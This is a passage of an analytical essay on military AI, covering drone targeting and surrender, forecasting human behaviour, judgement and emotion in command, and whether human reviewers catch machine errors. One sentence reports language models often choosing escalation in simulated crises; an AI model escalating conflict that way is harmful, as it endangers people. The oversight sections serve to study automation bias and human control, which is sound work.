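The steering modules described earlier take over for the last 400 to 500 metres of an attack drone's flight, or 14 to 18 seconds at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour. If a soldier drops his rifle in that time and the radio link is dead, the software keeps tracking his shape and nobody can call off the attack.

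Soldiers have successfully surrendered to drones when a person was watching through the camera. Iraqi soldiers on an island off Kuwait surrendered to a US Navy drone in 1991, and in 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to its drones. But having a person watching does not guarantee that a surrender will be accepted. In Iraq in February 2007, the crew of a US Apache helicopter reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them, according to US military logs that WikiLeaks released in 2010. The crew had understood that the men wanted to surrender, so a better sensor would not have saved them.

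### Why people are hard to forecast

The events commanders most want to foresee are rare. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there have been at most a few hundred uprisings in history, far fewer than the number of storms. Rarity also makes useless forecasts look accurate. If an enemy attacks on two days in every hundred, a program that always predicts calm is right 98% of the time.

The wording of a forecast can hide this scarcity. Probasco and colleagues contrast a screen that shows a 90% chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90% of cases where certain indicators appeared. The second wording prompts a commander to ask how many cases there were. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, even if the future resembles the past.

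People also change their behavior when others act on predictions about it. Suppose an enemy sends 70% of its convoys over a northern bridge and 30% over a southern one. A program that learns this and always predicts the northern bridge is right 70% of the time. If shelling of the northern bridge leads the enemy to choose by coin toss instead, the program's accuracy falls to 50%, and more data will not improve it. The accuracy falls because acting on the forecasts changed the enemy's behavior, not because the program is faulty. Civilians adapt too. Drivers who hear that a road is dangerous switch to the one that smugglers use, which makes them look like smugglers.

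Fear and desperation can change behaviour abruptly. A soldier who has held a trench for weeks may throw down his rifle after one more shell, and a man with no way out may charge. Recordings from the day before would show both men behaving steadily. Groups can change even more sharply, and Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a simple model of how. In a crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Each person sets off the next until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the riot stops at one person. The same would apply to a surrounded company in which each soldier will surrender only after a certain number of others have. Two such companies could look almost identical on every average an analyst might collect, yet one would surrender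 while the other fought.

### How well models forecast lives and wars

The best-known test of predicting individual people is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, mostly collected by the time the child was nine. Teams also saw how half the families were doing when the child was 15, and had to predict six outcomes for the other half, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job.

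A model scored 0 if it did no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 if it predicted perfectly. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means squared errors were 20% smaller than with the average guess, which makes the typical error only about 11% smaller. A model with four variables picked by an expert did nearly as well as the winners. For yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction, errors were small for families who did not experience the event and large for those who did.

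Part of the reason emerged when some of the same researchers interviewed 40 of the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split a model's expected squared error into two parts. With X for the recorded facts, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

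The last term is learning error, the difference between the prediction and the true average for people with the same recorded facts. Better algorithms and more examples reduce it. The term before it is irreducible error, the variation among people whose records are identical. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He had been attending online school from the basement during that school term and playing video games there, which nothing recorded by age nine could have revealed.

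The equation applies equally to two men who look the same on a drone's video, one about to surrender and one about to shoot. Training on another million images doesn't help a model tell them apart. Adding information to X might, such as sound from a microphone, a second camera angle or the men's responses to a shouted question.

Newer work has not overturned the 2020 result. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, trained thousands of models for each of 484 outcomes in the same study. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes, at around 0.6, included the teenager's height and whether the main carer was married to the child's other parent. Only height fits CSET's distinction, but the earlier surveys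 already contained most of the answer for both.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. The best model using a survey of 1,382 people identified 66% of those who did, and 91% of its positive predictions were right. The best model using official records on millions of people identified 64%, but only 55% of its positive predictions were right. Births were more common in the survey group, which explains some of the gap. The survey's advantage was that it asked whether people planned to have children, and the models became much worse when the organisers removed those answers. A language model and another advanced system did not beat older methods.

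Unlike an enemy planning an ambush, a soldier who wants to surrender is trying to make his intention known. This is one reason that published instructions and loudspeakers may help him more than better image recognition would.

Entrants in these contests tried to predict outcomes years ahead. Far less can happen to a person in ten seconds than in six years, so the results are weak evidence about whether software can predict someone's next few steps. They are stronger evidence that a large file on a person can omit the facts that decide what that person does.

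Forecasts of wars have a similar record. *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can...* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reviews a competition in which teams predicted changes in the number of deaths in armed conflicts from October 2020 to March 2021. Models beat a baseline, and a combination of them beat the average entry. But the organisers wrote that even sophisticated models still failed to predict cases where violence intensified, jumped to another region or died down.

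The next round, to which thirteen research institutions contributed, asked for a probability for each possible death toll. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the contest, reported that in February 2025, about eight months into the year-long live test, a simple benchmark called Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and smaller areas. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) explains that, for countries, this benchmark uses the death tolls of the past 12 months as its forecast. Assuming that next month will resemble the past year is hard to beat on average, but it fails when fighting breaks out on a quiet border, which is when a commander most needs a warning.

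### Where machines predict people well

Results from laboratory experiments are more favourable. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a language model retrained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Its training data covered 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. In the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), the model predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models (percentages converted from the researchers' score).

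Centaur also predicted choices well in some settings that differed from its training. Its training included games with two options and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-option game, it assigned a probability of about 66% to the choices people actually made, while the specialised model assigned 38%, little better than chance. This success under a modest distribution shift counts against any claim that machines cannot predict human choices.

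Critics have questioned how far this success extends. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts well on tasks it was trained on but struggles to behave like a person when it plays them itself, whereas Binz and his co-authors had found human-like play in several games. The critics also tried the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without notice and the player has to work out the new one. Centaur had not been trained on this test, and a specialised model predicted people's behaviour better. When Centaur played, it stuck to the old rule far more often than people do. This is the most worrying result for military use, because rules in war often change without notice.

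Another objection, made in *Not Even Wrong* (2025), is that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people think. Commanders may not need a mechanism while the predictions are right, but when conditions change, they can't tell whether a pattern still holds without knowing what causes it. Centaur also works only from text, as *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) notes, and its participants were choosing between options in an experiment, not under fire.

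AI has improved fastest at forecasting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI programs. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. For an event that happens, Metaculus calculates the score as 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability). If the professionals gave such an event a 50% chance, a 20-point gap would mean the AI team gave it about 41%, and a 0.26-point gap would mean it gave 49.9%. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual program.

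The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found a similar result on a separate benchmark, with several AI systems level with superforecasters, people who have outstanding forecasting records. However, the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and reports that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in work for clients. Good Judgment sells those forecasters' services and concedes that its sample is small. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence because it used new human forecasts, and it shows that machines can now forecast human affairs.

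### From months to seconds

Forecasting is easier in a tournament than on a street under fire. One question in the spring 2026 round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals had three days for each question, while the programs had 90 minutes and could search the news. Metaculus told its own programs to remember that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice suits car deliveries, but a frightened man with a rifle may change his mind in a second. An enemy also gains by doing the unexpected, whereas Tesla doesn't alter its deliveries to fool forecasters.

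Averages can also hide the errors that matter most, such as a near-certain misreading that proves fatal. Suppose a soldier gives a 50% chance that a man is surrendering, a program gives 1%, and the man is surrendering. The program loses 391 points under the Metaculus formula. If the two tie on everything else across 1,500 cases, the average gap is 0.26 points a case, the same as in the summer results.

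Maven detected the shepherd quickly, so speed is not the obstacle. Software can infer intent from a picture only if the picture shows some difference between a man who means to attack and a man who does not.

Driverless cars are the closest civilian comparison. Amir Rasouli and colleagues reported in *PIE* (2019) that a model was 79% accurate at identifying whether pedestrians in street video intended to cross. Even there, the researchers had to establish the pedestrians' intentions by asking other people to judge them from the clips. Pedestrians also have little reason to deceive drivers.

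A proper test would need people whose intentions the organisers knew. Volunteers could each receive a secret aim, such as attacking, fleeing, surrendering or reaching a wounded friend. Some would have orders to deceive, and some would switch aims on a signal. Drones would film them with the cameras used in combat, and the organisers would make three versions of each clip, ending ten, five and two seconds before the decisive act. The software, soldiers watching the same clips unaided, and soldiers using the software's advice would each give a probability for every aim. The organisers would have to report missed surrenders separately from missed attacks, and check whether the probabilities matched how often each aim proved correct. The site and the volunteers should be new to the developers, and the deceivers should get a second try after seeing which deceptions worked.

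To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of surrenders, a test would also have to include about 300 surrenders, and the system would have to recognise every one. If it missed one, the test would need about 470.

Staged trials would leave out the panic that makes real behaviour change so suddenly, because volunteers do not fear for their lives. Combat footage contains that panic, but when a strike kills a man, nobody learns what he was about to do. The most useful recordings would be of strikes that missed or were called off, where the camera kept running and showed whether the man went on to shoot, surrender or walk home.

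## What do human judgement and emotion add, and what do they cost?

Even if software could forecast perfectly what a running man on a drone's video will do next, someone would still have to decide whether stopping him is worth the danger to the family in the house behind him. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay call forecasting "prediction" and weighing such trade-offs "judgement". They draw this distinction in a 2022 article in the journal *International Security*, where they argue that AI makes people more important in war.

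### Deciding what matters

Prediction, in their sense, means using the information at hand to fill in what is missing, so it includes recognising a tank as well as forecasting an attack. Judgement "determines why prediction matters", according to the article's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022). An earlier essay by Goldfarb and Lindsay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), defines judgement more exactly as specifying payoffs, meaning how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

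The firing rule for vehicle alerts combines prediction and judgement. Software can estimate p, the probability that the target is genuine. The value of a correct strike (B), the harm of a wrong one (C) and the harm of leaving a real target alone (D) are judgements. Nobody can work out from drone footage, however much there is, that a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. If a commander decides that it is only four times as bad, and D is zero, the threshold drops from 95% to 80%. Strikes would then hit more enemies and more civilians, even though the software and its scores had not changed.

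People can make a judgement once, in advance, and have a machine apply it thousands of times. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this works when someone can state exactly which conditions call for which action. Their example is logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Strategy and command usually lack both, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to do better there. They consider automation risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, as in much targeting, because the machine will pursue the goal even when its information is wrong. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but disputed goals, so they recommend that people and machines work together on these tasks.

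Machines recently did very well at planning in DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment with Canadian and British participants in which software and human operators drew up plans for simulated battles. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best software's plans were workable and tactically sound, and the AI systems took less than a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. However, this compares the best software with typical human performance. Staff also had to add the effects of bad weather by hand because the simulation did not fully include them. In an earlier round, AI produced plans about 400 times faster than people, but Breaking Defense reported that some would not have worked.

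Even so, the gap in DASH 3 is large, and it counts against any general claim that officers plan better than software. The Air Force scored feasibility, such as whether a bomber has the fuel and escorts to reach its target. It did not score payoffs, such as whether the target is worth the lives of the bomber's crew, and the planners took the commander's intent as given. The foreword to US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026), which a note discloses was written with the help of AI, says that advantage "will not come from replacing military judgment with faster computation".

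People can also get the payoffs badly wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, recalls how the United States measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead, since captured territory meant little in that war. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the totals didn't measure how long the Viet Cong were prepared to go on fighting. When the historian Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed American commanders, only 2% considered the body count an effective measure. Gallitelli tells the story as a warning against trusting AI's numbers, but people chose this measure and falsified the counts, although software told to maximise the count would have made the same mistake faster.

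A machine might also learn to predict a commander's judgement. A model trained on her past choices, much as Centaur was trained on choices in psychology experiments, could estimate which risks she would accept. In familiar cases, that might be almost as good as asking her. In a new kind of crisis, the model would be extrapolating, and the commander herself might not know which risks she would accept until she faced them.

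### Reasoning from scant evidence

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023), two British scholars of international relations, argue that command depends on abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation of incomplete evidence. Machine learning works by induction, which draws general patterns from past cases. They hold that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not make AI capable of command.

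The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its standard form. Someone observes a surprising fact and sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, so they have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into thinking of possible explanations and choosing the best one.

A patrol might enter a market street at noon and find every shop shut. Someone may have warned the shopkeepers about a bomb, but a funeral or a strike would explain the closures equally well. Induction can help if the army has records of 20 earlier closures, three of which came before a bomb. It helps much less on the army's first day in town, or if the real explanation is one that nobody has recorded.

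Hunter and Bowen wrote about systems built for narrow tasks. In Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, two US Army War College instructors extend the argument to generative AI and say that such systems cannot reason abductively. That claim is hard to reconcile with what models did in 2026.

One success concerned the "seed" numbers behind widely used American encryption standards. The National Security Agency had supplied them without explanation, and the best available story was that an employee had derived them from a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's model, Claude, had traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result. This fits Peirce's pattern closely, since there were few clues and the right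 hypothesis made the puzzling numbers unsurprising. But the hypothesis was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the generator with the right starting time and see whether the same numbers come out. A patrol in a silent street has no such check and may have time for only one guess.

Evidence in war also tends to arrive bit by bit. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models evidence about cyberattacks in four to six instalments and asked them to name the group responsible after each one. In 314 of 400 trials (78.5%), the model gave the same answer every time. Only about 20% of final answers were correct, so at least 235 of those 314 trials ended with the wrong group. Only seven trials moved from a wrong first answer to a correct final one.

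The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum, tested none of the strongest models, and did not run the trials with people. The result is therefore a poor guide to the limit of what AI can do, but it is relevant to any army that puts a small, fast model on a laptop near the front.

In their notes, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle for AI. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* contains such questions, and war surely does too. But human players can't reliably answer them either, so undecidability is not a reason to prefer a human general.

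The claim that machine learning can never perform abductive reasoning now looks too strong. The narrower worry that a model may stick to its first explanation has better support. That would be a reason to prefer human commanders only if they were better at revising their own explanations.

### What emotion can add

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) treats emotion, along with culture and experience, as part of the "orient" stage of Boyd's decision cycle. He argues that this mixture gives people "a sporting chance" of making clear-eyed political and ethical judgements in the chaos of war.

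The Cuban missile crisis is the classic example of empathy with an enemy. On 27 October 1962, President Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev personally, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy publicly offered not to invade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later held this up as a model of empathy. Empathy does not fully explain the withdrawal, because Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Thompson's contribution was to understand Khrushchev's position accurately, which did not require sympathy for him.

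Reluctance to kill depends on feeling. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer collected memoirs by soldiers who had an easy shot at an enemy and did not take it. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too, and could not fire. He asked the corporal beside him whether he would shoot, and the corporal also refused.

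The laws of war let soldiers shoot an enemy who is smoking or half dressed, as long as he is not surrendering or out of the fight, and Walzer does not claim that these soldiers had a duty to hold fire. They held back because they suddenly saw a target as a man. But this restraint was unreliable. The poet Robert Graves, another of Walzer's examples, disliked the idea of shooting a German who was bathing, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man.

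Nobody knows how common such reluctance is. Walzer's cases come from memoirs, which show that some soldiers have held back but not what proportion did. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of infantrymen in combat fired their weapons, and writers still repeat the figure. Later historians found no sign that Marshall had ever collected the data to support it.

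Fear of the consequences can also restrain people, especially when nuclear weapons are involved. But a leader who is terrified of a surprise attack has a reason to strike first.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. A siren went off, and a screen displayed a warning that a missile had left a base in the United States. The system then reported four more launches, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

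Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he had only minutes, since a missile would take about half an hour to arrive. He reported that it was a false alarm. Ground radar later found no missiles. Investigators concluded that the warning system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flare of rocket engines, because the sun, the satellite and the clouds had lined up in a way the designers had not anticipated.

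Stanislav Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the 1983 missile alarm to be false. He thought the Americans, who had more than a thousand missiles, would not start a nuclear war with only five. He knew that the military had rushed the Oko warning system into service and that it still had faults. The specialists who watched the satellite's images could not see a missile. He also told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut".

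Some invented numbers show how much the first two reasons could lower the chance that the alarm was real. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any one night was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of Oko producing such a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Ignoring the number of missiles, the alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

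A program could do this calculation if someone had programmed in how an American attack would probably begin. With no such attack to learn from, Petrov had to work out what an attacker would want, which is the kind of reasoning Hunter and Bowen have in mind. Oko's computer could detect flares but not assess whether an attack made sense.

Reasoning explains most of Petrov's choice, though perhaps not all of it. He said in interviews that he had thought the odds were about even. If so, the probability alone could not have settled the matter, and he also had to judge which mistake would be worse. Wrongly reporting an attack might set off a nuclear war, while wrongly reporting a false alarm would leave the radars to detect the missiles a few minutes later. Dread may have made the first outcome more vivid to him, but a calm officer could have weighed the two the same way.

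The story is less reassuring about people in general. Petrov had a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the warning on. It is uncertain what would have happened then, but Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would probably have waited for more evidence. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet officers had decided to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

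### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the emotions of war do more harm than good. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, revenge and exhaustion, and in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

His strongest point concerns self-preservation. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot early because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait until the other side fires, or drive up to the car and look inside. In the firing rule, this lowers D. The threshold is 49% for a crew defending its ship from a missile, but it rises to 95% if only a replaceable robot is at risk, because D is then close to zero. The same army, with the same concern for civilians, can then demand far better evidence before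 firing. The advantage disappears when the robot is guarding people, because the risk to their lives raises D again.

Arkin also expected robots to combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, to avoid forcing new facts into an old interpretation, and to report crimes by the soldiers beside them. This reporting matters because soldiers often stay silent about each other's crimes.

In 2006, a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In both groups, 17% said that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About 10% admitted that they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian or damaged Iraqi property. If a comrade had injured or killed an innocent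 civilian, 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report it.

In one survey, troops who scored high on anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those who scored low. The survey can't prove that anger was the cause, since angry soldiers had often seen more fighting and lost more friends. People also tend to hide their own misconduct, so the true rates may be higher.

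Much of this misconduct, such as kicking a prisoner, is deliberate rather than a miscalculation. But a soldier who regards every civilian as an insurgent misjudges who is in front of him, and he will carry that error into decisions about whom to shoot. Anger causes both deliberate abuse and misjudgement, and Arkin's argument applies to both.

The main difficulty is that a robot without anger would also lack Lussu's reluctance. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of survivors and got the survivors out. A robot under orders to kill the villagers would have had no impulse to save them. Arkin's answer was an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks unlawful ones. It would stop a massacre only if the robot could recognise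 the victims as civilians and nobody in command had switched the governor off.

Arkin's design included a value he called guilt, which would rise after a strike did more damage than expected. Past a set level, the robot would lose the use of its weapons. The robot would not have to feel anything for this to work, which suggests that at least some of an emotion's effect on behaviour can be written as a rule.

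### The airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, the most advanced air defence system of its day. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet at around 380 knots and broadcasting a civilian identification code. But sailors in the control room told Captain Will Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and speeding up. He had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, many of which went out on a military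 frequency that an airliner could not receive.

The error seems to have begun when an operator briefly picked up a military identification code. Investigators thought it probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment was still set to that spot. After someone called out "F-14", the crew read what followed as an attack. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found no evidence that Aegis had malfunctioned. It blamed stress and "unconscious distortion of data", and used the term "scenario fulfilment" for fitting facts to an expected story. Arkin cites the shootdown as an example of an error a machine could avoid.

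The crew had reason to be afraid. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, and the Navy had blamed her captain for failing to defend the ship. But David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, saw on his own equipment that the same aircraft was climbing and correctly judged that it was no threat. His ship was not in the gun battle, so he was under less stress than the captain who misjudged it.

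This is the best single case for Arkin's view, because Aegis recorded the facts correctly and frightened sailors misreported them. But Aegis might still have shot down the airliner if it had been in charge. It had measured the aircraft's height and speed but had not identified it as an Airbus. It would have held fire if its rules required an attacker to be descending, but it might well have fired if they relied on course, distance and radio silence. Automated Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft. The display was also partly to blame for the sailors' mistake, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing. Sailors had to work that out from changing figures on a small screen in the middle of a battle.

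Like the language models in the cyberattack trials, the crew settled on an explanation early and kept it even as contrary evidence came in. Fear and gunfire help to explain the crew's error, and a calmer captain avoided it, but stress does not explain the models' error.

### Reading an emotion and being moved by it

Language models have outscored people on the usual tests of emotional intelligence, an ability that critics often say military AI lacks. In the main comparison, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

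Each question describes a situation in words and offers several answers. In one, a colleague is being praised for an idea he stole from Michael, and the test-taker chooses what Michael should do. The correct answer is to talk to his superior, rather than argue with the colleague, resent him in silence or steal an idea back. Some of these questions might have been in the models' training data. But when the researchers had ChatGPT-4 write new tests and gave both old and new versions to 467 people, the two were about equally difficult, which suggests that the model had learned more than a list of answers.

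The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may score higher. The bigger limitation is that each test question gives a clear written account of events in which nobody is lying, while a drone operator has only a blurred figure seen from above, who may be pretending. The scores show that models are good at identifying how people usually feel and how to calm them down. That could help with drafting a surrender appeal or warning a commander that an ultimatum will humiliate the other side. Thompson gave Kennedy advice of this kind, which a present-day model might also have offered.

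Being moved by someone differs from reading their feelings because it changes what a person is willing to do. A torturer may read fear accurately and use it to choose the next question. Lussu hardly needed to read the Austrian's feelings. He saw a man light a cigarette and no longer wanted to shoot. A high score on a test of reading emotions therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, and language models have often chosen to escalate in simulated crises.

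Whether any AI system has feelings is unsettled, but an army can ask how the system behaves without knowing the answer. It can order a machine to hold fire on a lone man who poses no immediate danger, and the machine may obey more consistently than Graves's sergeant would have. Orwell had no rule about men holding up their trousers when he chose not to shoot one, but for a machine, someone has to think of the case beforehand and describe it in terms that a camera can detect.

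## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

When critics raise cases that nobody described to the machine in advance, armed forces usually reply that a person supervises every attack. That person is supposed to notice the man holding up his trousers, or the irrigation pipe that looks like a gun. Sometimes this works. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship, though nobody checked the chatbot's finding until aircraft were in the air.

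### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It leads to errors of commission, such as when a soldier fires on a tractor because the screen labels it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as when a soldier overlooks a real launcher because the screen shows no box around it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar error when they believed the airliner was descending while Aegis showed it climbing. An army can't solve the problem by telling soldiers to distrust the screen, because they would also ignore it when it was right.

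Reviewers can also start confirming by reflex. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. The messages rarely mattered, so operators got used to pressing P to restart the machine, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. An analyst who spends all day dismissing false marks on a map could form the opposite habit and dismiss a real one.

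### What the reviewer can check against

People sometimes read an image better than software does, as with the striped Russian trucks, and then a second look at the same image helps. It doesn't help when the image is ambiguous. If a blurred shape fits a pipe and a gun equally well, looking longer won't settle which it is, but a reviewer who knows that local farmers are laying pipes that week has a reason to doubt a "gun" label. A reviewer who sees only a label, a score and a ranking is in a worse position, because they can't check the image at all.

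In the earlier illustration of a district with 10,000 vehicles, the good-weather software gave 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones. A reviewer who sees only the alerts can't tell them apart. If the reviewer approves them all, about 48% of the approved alerts will be correct, and approving half at random gives the same percentage on average. If a scout on the ground instead checked each flagged vehicle, recognising 90% of the military ones and mistaking 10% of the civilian ones for military, the scout would confirm 81 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alerts would be correct.

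That improvement depends on the scout making different mistakes than the software does. If headquarters first tells the scout that the truck is a missile launcher, the scout may see a launcher, and much of the benefit disappears.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show what happens when a crew has little to check the machine against. Both involved the Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at them. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Patriot followed fixed rules rather than learning from examples, so the accidents are evidence about how people supervise machines but provide little evidence about learned software.

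Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

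In the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British board of inquiry blamed a combination of faults. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types found worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

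The computer used the missing reply to help choose the symbol, so the two were not independent pieces of evidence for the crew.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute, but John Hawley, a psychologist who studied both accidents for the US Army Research Laboratory, put it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may count from different moments. The board added that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

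Crews had also learned to react fast and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

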